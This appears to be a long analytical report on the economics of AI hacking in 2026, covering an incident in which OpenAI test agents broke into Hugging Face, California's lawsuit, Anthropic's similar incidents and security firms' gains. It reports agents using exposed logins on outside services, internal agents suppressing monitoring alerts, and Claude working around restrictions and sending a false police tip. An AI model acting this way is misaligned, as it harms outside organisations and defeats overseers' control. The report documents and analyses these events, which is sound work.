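| Fixing the flawed software service | JFrog, the company that makes it | Amount unknown |
| Investigations by the FBI and the states | Taxpayers | Amount unknown |

The agents used exposed login details for accounts on other online services, and the table leaves out the owners of those accounts. OpenAI found four such accounts linked to the attack and saw no evidence of wider damage to those services.

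### Launches and customers

OpenAI lost no sales by shutting down the research model, since it had never meant to sell the model. The company said the incident had not affected customers' data or interrupted its products.

The attack on Hugging Face did not stop Sam Altman from going to Washington in late July to press for the quick release of OpenAI's latest model. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* described that model as the one that had just hacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI said on 28 July that no model it was planning to release had taken part. Axios may have meant GPT-5.6 Sol, which did take part and which the US government had held back for a while, according to Saxe.

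On 7 August, soon after the attack, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had "critical" hacking abilities, and that it would delay development until it had suitable safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Astra had no part in the attack, according to OpenAI, and the company's safety rules required the delay whether or not the attack had happened. Only some of the cost of the delay can therefore be attributed to the attack. The delay lasted less than four months, since GPT-6.2 Astra was publicly available by early December.

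No published account of the attack describes customers leaving OpenAI because of it. Comparing the company's revenue before and after July wouldn't show whether any had left, because the government's hold on GPT-5.6 and the wait for Astra would also have affected sales. Saxe expects customers to impose some discipline in the long run, since no business wants a coding agent that occasionally hacks another company. But the agents at fault ran without the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get, so a customer could reasonably conclude that the product it pays for is as safe as before.

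The incident may even have brought OpenAI some business. In its announcement on 21 July, OpenAI called the attack "unprecedented", stressed how capable the models were and encouraged other defenders to apply for the restricted-access programme. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the announcement was publicity first and an apology second. OpenAI had good reason to warn other companies about what its models could do. But the warning also advertised the models, and OpenAI later sold security products based on the same abilities.

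### California's lawsuit

The largest known legal threat came on 16 November, four months after the attack, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to use a flawed environment without proper oversight to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

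In its suit, California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting agents into other organisations' systems. It also claims that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers a whole community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports the state's argument that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of such tests.

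Bonta said that the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents". The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 separate attacks on outsiders. The complaint mentions others, including access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June. It also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents used inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

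California wants a court to order OpenAI to adopt safer practices, including monitoring and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. It also wants OpenAI to restore any money or property gained through unfair competition, give up its profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 for each violation. The penalty applies separately to each defendant, and the suit so far names two, OpenAI's foundation and its main company.

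The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted once against each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. If the court instead counted each person who had read a misleading statement about safety, a million readers would mean $2.5 billion per defendant. Taking away profits may not be a stronger remedy, because OpenAI never sold the model that did most of the damage. The state would have to show what the company gained by testing carelessly, perhaps money saved or time gained over its rivals.

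OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, in an email quoted by Broadband Breakfast. No court has ruled on the claims.

The nuisance claim has an advantage over an ordinary claim for damages because it can address danger as well as damage already done. The agents had enough access to do far more harm at Hugging Face than they did. One of them proposed a change to the company's private code, though nobody put it into use. A firm that is liable only for actual damage pays little if it gets lucky, even when its carelessness could have caused a disaster.

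### Anthropic's incidents

Pusateri was right that OpenAI was not alone. Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure and reported that its models had broken into outside companies' systems too. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Meta made a similar admission.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune described one case in which Claude had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police treated the tip as spam and called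 the two months Anthropic took to find and report it "unacceptable".

If Anthropic is right about the impact, the incidents caused little damage for anyone to pay for. The main known disadvantage for Anthropic is that it loses realistic tests, since it can't observe how a model would behave on the internet if the model has no internet access. Saxe describes the same trade-off in training, where developers give models more access to the outside world because they want them to be useful there. The incidents did not prevent Anthropic from listing its shares in November.

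### How much of the harm have the developers paid for?

If all 200 Hugging Face employees had worked on nothing but the incident for a month, at $25,000 each, their time would have cost $5 million. The true cost of staff time is probably lower, but this rough estimate leaves out the stolen code and any loss of trust among Hugging Face's users. OpenAI has given Hugging Face some help in kind, but it had announced no payment towards these losses by early August.

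OpenAI bears a larger share of the damage if its own losses count, as they do in the model from *The Security Cost of Intelligence*. Suppose that the disruption cost OpenAI $50 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that outsiders lost $5 million. OpenAI would then have borne 91% of the total without paying Hugging Face anything. But much of OpenAI's spending went on monitoring and stronger sandboxes, which it arguably should have had already, and spending on overdue precautions doesn't count as damage. If only $5 million of the $50 million was damage, OpenAI's share falls to half.

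OpenAI's incentive to be careful depends more on its total loss than on how much of that loss reached the victim. OpenAI did lose from the attack, and its loss may well exceed the harm done to Hugging Face so far. It is harder to say whether the loss is large enough to make developers careful, because it also has to reflect the worse incidents that the same carelessness could have caused.

OpenAI's costs from the attack are also still growing. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Alabama opened an investigation in August, and Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the attack. The first lawsuit by a US state over Meta's scam advertisements came years after the earliest internal documents, which suggests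 that four months is too soon to judge the cost to OpenAI. KQED notes that OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company was tied to an agreement with Bonta's office, so the company also has a continuing relationship with him.

California's lawsuit followed months of public alarm about AI, which could also lead to a law that restricts testing or delays releases. Such a law could cost OpenAI far more than any penalty for a single break-in. But California has reason to be careful, because half of the $366 billion in AI-related venture capital that it attracted in 2026 was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times. A new law would probably slow OpenAI's rivals too, so OpenAI would lose less ground than if it alone had to test more carefully.

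## Do developers profit by selling protection against what their models can do?

The hacking skills that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face are also a product. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each began offering selected customers models unusually good at breaking into software, so that the customers could find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did.

### One ability with two uses

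Many software flaws begin with a programmer's mistaken assumption, for example that no message will be longer than the space set aside for it. To find such a flaw, a model reads the code and looks for an input that the program would mishandle, then writes that input and runs it to see whether the program fails. These steps are the same for an attacker and a defender. The attacker then writes an *exploit*, code that uses the failure to crash the machine or take control of it, while the defender rewrites the faulty lines and runs the input again to check the repair.

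Defenders often want the exploit as well, because it proves that a flaw is dangerous, and a large company may have thousands of suspected flaws and time to repair only some. Shao (2026) explains in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that researchers may break into a server to learn what an attacker could do there. General-purpose models restrict such work because criminals use the same methods.

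Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes some of the software flaws that Mythos Preview found. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. In the Linux kernel, the core software of most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user's access to complete control. Anthropic reported these flaws to the maintainers, who repaired them, but a criminal with the same model could have exploited them instead.

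A developer can't easily remove the harmful uses of this ability and keep the useful ones, but it can choose who gets access. Anthropic offers approved customers "reduced blocking classifiers", which are looser versions of the filters that stop its public models from giving risky answers. OpenAI trains its cyber models both to hack better and to refuse less. These customers therefore benefit partly from a loosening of the developer's own safeguards. The safeguards still serve a purpose, since without them criminals could have the same access. But the stricter the public model is, the more a security team gains from access to the restricted one.

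Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative with Fable 5, its public model launched in June, and that some legitimate security work might be blocked. Hugging Face ran into the same problem after the July attack. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) notes that some other American companies already had special access at the time.

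### How access became a product

In February 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Code Security, a tool that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs. The same month, OpenAI released a new model and reserved some sensitive uses for security professionals it had vetted. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate an attack and described the limits as a precaution.

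Anthropic went further on 7 April, when it announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. It gave access to the partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised these organisations up to $100 million in usage credits, an average of at most about $2 million each. It also gave $4 million in cash to groups that support open-source software. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. By June Anthropic was expanding the scheme to about 200 organisations, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026).

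OpenAI introduced its own programme, Daybreak, in May and later divided it into two tiers, as TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* reports. Daybreak Blue is for common defensive work, such as reviewing code and investigating incidents. Daybreak Red is for specialists who need a model that will help them simulate attacks.

Most companies don't employ such specialists, so OpenAI also sells through firms that do. Its partner programme began in June, according to ITPro, and grew in August to include consultancies such as Accenture and PwC as well as the security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes two ways of reselling. A partner can build the model into a product its customers already use, or the partner's staff can run the model and give the customer the results. Either way, the customer doesn't get direct access to the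 model. OpenAI ends *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) by inviting readers to contact their security provider or "speak with our sales team".

Google followed on 2 September with the Fairwind Program, which had more than 650 partners at launch. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, presents it as a cheaper alternative to the largest models. It combines a small model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, with CodeMender, an agent that writes and tests repairs. According to Shao, Google has since begun offering vetted defenders its much stronger Gemini 4 Argon without the usual restrictions on hacking.

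The next day OpenAI launched Astra and announced its $1 billion pledge, which covers subsidised access, training and technical support. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water and electricity suppliers, local governments, small banks and others with little money for security. In October Anthropic reorganised its own scheme into three tiers. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its fourth security model of the year, to a small group of Daybreak Red customers.

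| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme | Glasswing, now part of the Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak | Fairwind |
| Reported size | About 200 organisations (June) | 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces (September) | More than 650 partners (September) |
| Tiers | Three | Two | None announced at launch |
| Free or subsidised help | Up to $100m in credits and $4m in cash, then a $35m credit fund | $1bn over six months | Over $100m in security funding in total, including free clinics |
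| Resale | Integrations with security partners | Partners' products and managed services | Partners may not sell access to the models |

Vetting limits misuse, but it also gives the developer detailed knowledge of its best customers. Google runs background checks on applicants and requires them to track which employees use the model, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. OpenAI may check identities, monitor the work and define in advance which systems a partner can test. These conditions are sensible for giving others access to a hacking tool, but they also let a developer favour one security vendor over another, which is why Axios used the word "kingmakers".

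### How much money do they make?

The research firm Gartner forecast in September that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity would nearly double, from $25.9 billion in 2025 to $51.3 billion in 2026. Shao reports that OpenAI sees security as an important way to increase its sales to businesses. In August the company hired a chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic, from the security software industry.

In October Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told Bloomberg Television that she expected cybersecurity to be "a big driver of our business", but gave no revenue forecast, according to Asianet Newsable. She had also told The Economist that it would be a "huge business" for OpenAI within two years, according to EconoTimes' *AI Firms Build Cybersecurity Businesses as Model Risks Grow* (2026). The article also reports that Anthropic named cybersecurity as a near-term opportunity in its prospectus of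 26 October. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that a model able to find weaknesses can also exploit them.

There is no known figure for what either company earns from security. Gartner's forecast covers all suppliers, and much of that money goes to security vendors. Newcomer's *OpenAI & Anthropic Could Profit from Cyber-Defense Tools*, published in September, put OpenAI's revenue at over $40 billion a year and Anthropic's at a reported $65 billion, based on their current rate of sales. If the two companies together took a tenth of the market Gartner describes, they would earn about $5 billion, or roughly 5% of their combined revenue. That would be a valuable business, but small compared with their income from coding and general use.

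Separate accounts for security might still miss part of the gain. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* attributes Anthropic's growth to Mythos and coding. But at first only about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview, and many of them had free credits. If Mythos raised sales in its first months, it probably did so mostly by making Anthropic look like the leading developer and drawing customers to its other models.

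The subsidies are also hard to value. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the pledge as credit against OpenAI's own products. The cost to OpenAI is mainly the computing power and staff time that defenders use. If a dollar of credit costs 40 cents to provide, a figure chosen only for illustration, the $1 billion would cost OpenAI about $400 million, and less if defenders don't use it all. OpenAI may also recover some of that spending, because defenders who try its products with free credits may later pay for them.

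### The arsonist and the fire extinguishers

On 27 August OpenAI published an open letter warning that attacks using AI would become far more widespread "in the coming months". More than 100 organisations signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) summarised the letter as saying that organisations had only months to prepare.

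The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, asks every organisation to treat security as an immediate priority, and security vendors to test their products against the latest models. It asks AI developers to provide access, training and "significant funding". It also asks governments to pay for the defence of essential services and to expand trusted access programmes (schemes such as Daybreak and Glasswing) faster. As signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore asking governments to fund cyber defence and to widen the use of products that they sell.

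John Gallagher, a vice president at the security company Viakoo, compared a developer that releases stronger models while warning of imminent disaster to "an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". The remark seems to have appeared first in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026), which quoted an email he sent on the day of the letter. *Security Leaders Discuss OpenAI’s Call for Collaboration on Cyber Defense* (Alger, 2026) published his fuller comments a day later. He thought the letter might be self-serving publicity and an attempt to shift liability from the developers to the organisations about to be attacked, but he also called its technical premise sound and said urgent action was needed. Gallagher has a stake too, since he wants urgent funding for automated repair of connected devices, and Viakoo sells security for such devices.

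Chris Hughes of Noma Security, another vendor, told Alger that many of the letter's signatories are cloud companies, AI developers and security vendors, and that they gain when businesses spend more on security. The blog flyingpenguin found 116 signatories and could verify 108 of them. Its tables include 14 established security vendors and 15 security start-ups. No hospital, water utility or government had signed, although the letter lists hospitals and water plants among those most at risk.

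The list also includes buyers of security, however. Citigroup, Visa, Mastercard and General Motors signed, and they would have to pay for much of the protection the letter recommends. Another signatory, the Center for Internet Security, runs a network through which utilities, public hospitals and local governments share warnings of attacks, so it indirectly represented some of the victims missing from the list. The Center also had its own interest. Its network had lost its federal agreement in 2025, as flyingpenguin notes. A week after the letter, OpenAI announced a training scheme with the Center.

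The signatories' interest in selling security doesn't make their warning false or exaggerated. Nine days before the letter, three US government agencies had issued an alert about attackers using AI-written programs against industrial equipment. SiliconANGLE noted that the letter contained no deadlines, spending pledges or measurable targets, but OpenAI made a large pledge within a week.

The comparison with arson overstates the developers' intent, because an arsonist wants the fire. OpenAI and Anthropic built models that are good at hacking largely because they wanted models that are good at coding, and Anthropic says Mythos Preview's hacking ability results from its coding and reasoning skills. Both companies would have had a strong commercial reason to build those models even if they had never sold any protection. A fairer charge is that they knowingly made attacks easier, leave much of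 the cost to others, and now earn money from people who need to defend themselves.

### Would the danger have come anyway?

The developers' main defence is that holding back a model would only delay the danger. A post on Bruce Schneier's blog goes further than most, calling all attempts at control futile, including limits on who can use a model and a pause in research. According to the post, most controls apply in only one country and don't reach models that people run on their own computers. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, former Meta security lead Joshua Saxe expects governments to turn open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, into weapons, including China's GLM and Kimi.

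There is some evidence that different teams find the same flaws independently. OpenAI said a researcher had used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Google's security company Wiz had found it separately, so the flaw would have been discovered even if OpenAI had never built the model.

The defence works less well for the leading developers as a group. OpenAI can say that Anthropic would have built such a model, and Anthropic can say the same of OpenAI and Google. Each may be right, but together they created the ability before it would have appeared in open-weight models or state programmes. If that would have taken another year, the leading developers are responsible for the extra danger during that year, and also for the better tools that defenders had.

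Developers try to give defenders a head start. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with organisations whose software millions of people rely on, so that they could repair it before similar models spread. Flynn calls this an "adaptation window". Anthropic presumably lost some sales by keeping the model off the open market, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was motivated only by money. The head start helps organisations in the programme most, but repairs to shared software also protect people outside it.

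Saxe thinks AI has favoured defenders so far, and every researcher interviewed for The Economist's *Examining the Mythos* thought AI hacking tools would probably help defenders more than attackers in the long run. Before then, however, an attack can still bankrupt a company or force a hospital to close its emergency department.

### Have the tools repaired anything?

The best reason to treat developers' security offers as more than advertising is that their models have helped repair software flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, repaired 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. In March Anthropic said that an older version of Claude had found almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025. Claude Security, a product that uses one of Anthropic's public models, helped customers repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to CyberScoop. The repairs also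 protect against attackers who don't use AI.

Finding flaws is easier than repairing them, though. Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, but that figure doesn't show how many they had fixed. OpenAI's *Daybreak* is more informative about the open-source projects it helps:

| Stage | Number | Share of findings |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 1,885 | 100% |
| Repairs written and tested | 661 | 35% |
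| Repairs accepted by the projects | 458 | 24% |

Some of the 1,885 findings may turn out to be harmless or mistaken, and maintainers may accept more repairs later, but they still have to sort through the findings. OpenAI pairs its models with experts from the security firm Trail of Bits, who check the findings first. Anthropic also offers open-source projects a free scanner, but nobody checks its reports before they arrive. Anthropic warns that some may be wrong, so unpaid volunteers may have to check them.

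The organisations that support those volunteers have mostly welcomed the help. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* warned of a "tidal wave" of flaws found with AI and argued that maintainers needed AI tools to cope. The Foundation is a Glasswing partner and distributed $2.5 million of Anthropic's money, so it isn't neutral. But maintainers who face more reports because of AI have good reason to want AI that helps handle them.

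Much of the help is free. In August, Anthropic added a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Google has paid $36 million towards 35 clinics that give free hands-on help to more than 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and local utilities. Other customers pay, since the Anthropic scheme that now covers approved security work isn't available on the company's free plan, according to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

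### Do sales grow with the danger?

Developers would have a reason to welcome worse attacks if their security income rose only when attacks worsened. If repairs reduced that income, they would gain most from a single rush to clean up old software. A founder told the newsletter Newcomer that many of the flaws the new tools repair are in older systems. Newcomer raised the possibility that spending could rise sharply while companies clean up this code and then decline.

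Discoveries since then suggest the rush may last longer than that. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Cyber on Firefox after the 271 repairs, researchers using the model found 81 more high-severity flaws, all previously unknown. They also wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. That was more than five times the number in a July study that used GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of these flaws may have been in newly written code, but the increase in only a few months suggests that a stronger model can find flaws that a weaker one missed.

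Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and this year's best model can find 300 of them. The owner repairs all 300 and then has little reason to scan the old code again with the same model. Next year's model can find 500, including the 300 already repaired. Attackers could use it to find the other 200, so the owner pays for another scan. If models stopped improving, the owner would need to scan only new code. In this example, revenue from repeat scans depends on how fast models improve, which developers partly control.

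Selling protection probably doesn't explain why developers improve their models quickly, though it adds a little to their incentive. A developer that stopped improving its models would lose some repeat sales of security scans, but it would also lose coding customers to its rivals, and those customers bring in far more money.

Slow repairs could also keep demand for protection high. *Mythos and reality*, an article in The Economist, reports industry speculation that the number of software flaws reported each year could soon rise tenfold to 480,000. One consultant expects AI to find flaws faster than people can write repairs. Gallagher describes the pace of repair in factories and power plants as "glacial", because operators must schedule each shutdown and a machine that fails to restart can be very expensive. Owners need other protection until the flaws are repaired.

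Greater danger explains only part of this spending. Erik Bernhardsson, the co-founder of the AI company Modal, told Newcomer that his firm uses the models partly in place of expensive outside consultants. Another founder said that continuous security monitoring has become cheap enough to be worthwhile. These customers are buying a cheaper or better service, and they might have bought it even if attacks had stayed the same. The investment firm Wedbush says that companies are redistributing their security budgets rather than expanding them, according to Asianet Newsable. If so, some of the developers' gain comes at the expense of older suppliers. No published figures show what share of sales depends on the added danger.

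### Can customers change supplier?

Customers who can easily switch suppliers have some protection against high prices. But switching can be costly, and Mint's September editorial warned that a market built around a small group of suppliers might also exclude small firms and public bodies with tight budgets. Newcomer wrote that buyers who dislike paying the companies that caused the problem "might not have much choice".

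Security companies and their customers have some choice of AI developer. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco work with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so each could shift work from one to the other. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* argues that customers who get Daybreak through tools they already own avoid depending on a single vendor. But this shifts some of the dependence to the tool vendors, which still need a model from a developer. Hugging Face's use of a Chinese open-weight model shows that a capable team can do some of this work without any of the three American developers.

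Vetting makes switching slower. A company approved by Anthropic has to apply again to OpenAI or Google, and Fairwind applicants go through Google's cloud sales staff. Daybreak also keeps a shared file of what it has learned about a customer's systems, including who is responsible for each part and which problems remain open, so that later scans can build on earlier ones. A rival's model could probably read the file too, if the customer is free to take it elsewhere.

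Governments can also interrupt the supply. In June a group of executives and technical leaders published an *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* asking the US government to lift export controls on Fable and Mythos. A foreign bank that had built its defences around those models could have lost access to them because of a US government decision, even if it had a good relationship with Anthropic.

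The clearest test of whether recipients depend on Daybreak may come in early March 2027, when the six months OpenAI set for its $1 billion pledge end. Many of the water utilities and local governments the pledge is meant for have little money for security, and OpenAI's announcement did not include a price for continuing after the subsidy ends. Organisations that have used the credits to repair old flaws may be able to manage with a cheaper model, but those that have come to rely on Daybreak for daily monitoring will have to find the money, switch to another supplier or go without.

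## What do security companies gain from AI attacks?

Selling protection is the main business of security vendors, but a sideline for OpenAI and Google. The vendors report sales only every three months, and those figures combine the effects of many attacks, whereas their share prices can react within minutes. Researchers have therefore often used share prices to estimate how much the vendors gain from an attack.

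### How an event study works

A vendor's shares may rise on the day of an attack only because the whole market rose. An *event study* tries to remove that part. The researcher looks at some months of ordinary trading before the attack, works out how closely the share follows the market, and uses the result to predict its return on the day:

predicted return = α + β × market return

Here β measures how strongly the share responds to the market, and α is the share's average return on a day when the market doesn't move. The *abnormal return* is the actual return minus the predicted one.

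Suppose a vendor's β is 1.2 and its α is zero. On the day after an attack, the market rises by 1% and the vendor's shares rise by 3.7%. The predicted return is 1.2%, so the abnormal return is 2.5%. If the company was worth $40 billion that morning, the researcher would attribute $1 billion of the increase in its value to the attack.

A 2.5% difference between a share's actual and predicted return on the day of one attack proves little about the attack's effect. If the share's return typically differs from its prediction by 2% on a quiet day, 2.5% is not unusual. Over 25 unrelated attacks, the typical error in the average shrinks to 0.4% (2% divided by the square root of 25), so an average difference of 2.5% would rarely occur by chance. The method also assumes that investors learned of each attack that day and that nothing else important happened to the company.

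### What happened after earlier attacks

Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004), in *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value*, studied companies that had announced a breach. Within two days of the announcement, the breached firms lost 2.1% of their market value on average, or about $1.65 billion per breach. Over the same period, companies that developed security technology had an average abnormal return of 1.36%, a total gain of about $1.06 billion.

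Two later studies also found that security companies' shares gained after attacks. Castillo and Falzon (2018), in *An Analysis of the Impact of WannaCry Cyberattack on Cybersecurity Stock Returns*, found that these shares rose more than expected on the first trading day after WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world in May 2017 and demanded payment to unlock them. Afshani (2019), in *Cyberterrorism and its Dramatic Impact on Insurance and Security Companies*, looked at 15 large attacks. One day after 11 of them, security companies and insurers had higher returns than expected on average, and security companies gained more than insurers.

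Both results are weaker than they sound. Fifteen coin tosses produce 11 or more heads about 6% of the time. WannaCry was a single event, and security shares tend to move together, so twenty of them rising on the same morning is closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Marechal, Celeny and colleagues corrected for this correlation and for the extra volatility that an event causes. They found no statistically significant effect across the market for incidents between 2012 and 2022. They measured the effect on shareholder value in general, so their result doesn't rule out a gain for security vendors, but it suggests that effects reported in older studies could be noise.

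Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, gives a more recent estimate for the victims. Since 2023, American listed companies have had to report any computer incident that a reasonable investor would consider important. Block took 54 of these reports from 36 companies and compared the share price on the day before each filing with the price five trading days after it. The average fall was 3.07%. Companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49%, while larger ones gained 0.43%. These figures are not adjusted for market movements, so part of the fall may have nothing to do with the breaches. Block did not examine what happened to security vendors.

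### The fall and rise of security shares in 2026

In all these cases the attack hurt the victim and, if anything, helped the vendor. But news about AI can also hurt vendors, because a model that finds software flaws might replace their products.

Investors feared this in April 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on Tuesday 7 April, and on Thursday 9 April Zscaler's shares fell 11.4%, CrowdStrike's 7.5%, SentinelOne's 5.4% and Palo Alto Networks' 3.9%, according to CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*. The main share indexes rose that day, so the falls relative to the market were probably even larger. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks fell even though both were partners in Project Glasswing.

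Security companies' shares had started falling earlier in the year, as Anthropic and its rivals announced a series of new AI abilities. *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?* (Privette, 2026) tracks the 13 largest listed security companies. As a group, they had lost 19.8% since the start of the year by the end of March, against 4.8% for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. At their April low, they were down 25.6%.

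The basket then began to rise, and by the end of September it was 74.0% above its January level, while the S&P 500 had gained 11.6%. A similar basket kept by the bank Goldman Sachs roughly doubled between early April and late September, according to The Daily Upside's *Cybersecurity Stocks Soar Amid Mounting Concern Over AI Hacks*.

Privette thinks investors misread the business in April. Repairing a flaw takes far more work than finding it, so every new list of flaws from an AI developer created work for the vendors. The columnist Camilla Palladino adds that vendors learn from an attack on one customer how to protect all the others, an advantage that a developer can't easily copy. She also cites research by the investment firm Bernstein that found more than 80% of attacks exploit human weaknesses, for example through stolen identities and passwords. A model that scans code does little against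 such attacks.

AI agents also broke into Hugging Face and other organisations during these months, but the Hugging Face attack came in July, too late to explain the rally's earlier gains. By the end of June, Privette's basket had already risen at least 34% from its April low and was back above its January level.

Asianet Newsable reported that by mid-October, share gains for the year ranged from about 3.5% at Zscaler to about 170% at Okta, which checks the identity of people and programs logging in to company systems. *Die besten Cybersecurity-Aktien 2026* (2026), a German comparison of 17 security shares, lists gains by 4 December of 164% for Okta, 153% for Palo Alto Networks, 128% for CrowdStrike and 32% for Zscaler. Only Check Point, an older maker of firewalls, was down for the year, by 2%.

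The shares did not rise steadily between those dates, and much of the latest gain came in a single week. On 2 December three US government agencies said that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use, and urged a faster move to new methods. finanzen.at's *One Government Warning Sent Cybersecurity Stocks Surging and Bitcoin Plunging* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Cloudflare, Fortinet and Zscaler closed between 11% and 14% higher the next day. They gained between 23% and 29% over the week. CrowdStrike must therefore have been up only about 80% for the year when the week began.

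That jump is probably the year's clearest example of investors responding to a danger from AI, because it was unusually large and had an obvious cause and a known date. However, it followed a warning rather than an attack. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", and that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. MarketWatch's *Cybersecurity stocks jump and bitcoin slumps* (2026) reports that eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the call to upgrade in a joint statement. Cloudflare was also one of the eight, and its shares were among those that jumped.

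### Have sales risen as much as share prices?

Sales show what customers have bought, while a share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years, and investors can be wrong.

CrowdStrike reported revenue of $1.58 billion for the three months to the end of October, 28% more than a year earlier. Security vendors mostly sell subscriptions, so analysts also watch annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of all current subscriptions. CrowdStrike added a net $419 million in annual recurring revenue during the quarter, 58% more than in the same quarter of 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026). The company now expects its net addition for the full financial year to be about 45% larger than the previous year's, according to TradingPedia's *CRWD Stalls as Mixed Target Moves Meet Tech Weakness* (2026).

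Palo Alto Networks announced revenue of $3.44 billion for the same three months, up 39%, and its chief executive, Nikesh Arora, credited an "unprecedented threat environment". Some of that growth came from acquiring other firms, including the identity-security company CyberArk, whose sales now count as its own. Acquisitions also help explain why its operating profit under standard accounting rules fell from $309 million to $96 million, according to the German analysis *Palo Alto Networks Aktienanalyse*. The company raised its revenue forecast for the year by about 3%, from about $14.15 billion to about $14.55 billion, which is a modest increase compared with the rise in its share price, which has more than doubled.

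The table compares each company's share price on 4 December with its latest revenue growth. The last column shows how much more investors now pay for each dollar of sales than in January. This measure is rough because it ignores changes in the number of shares, and the two growth rates cover slightly different periods.

| Company | Share price since January | Latest yearly revenue growth | Change in price per dollar of sales |
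|---|---|---|---|
| Okta | +164% | 11% | +138% |
| Palo Alto Networks | +153% | 39% | +82% |
| CrowdStrike | +128% | 28% | +78% |
| SentinelOne | +113% | 22% | +74% |
| Cloudflare | +95% | 36% | +43% |
| Check Point | −2% | 3% | −5% |

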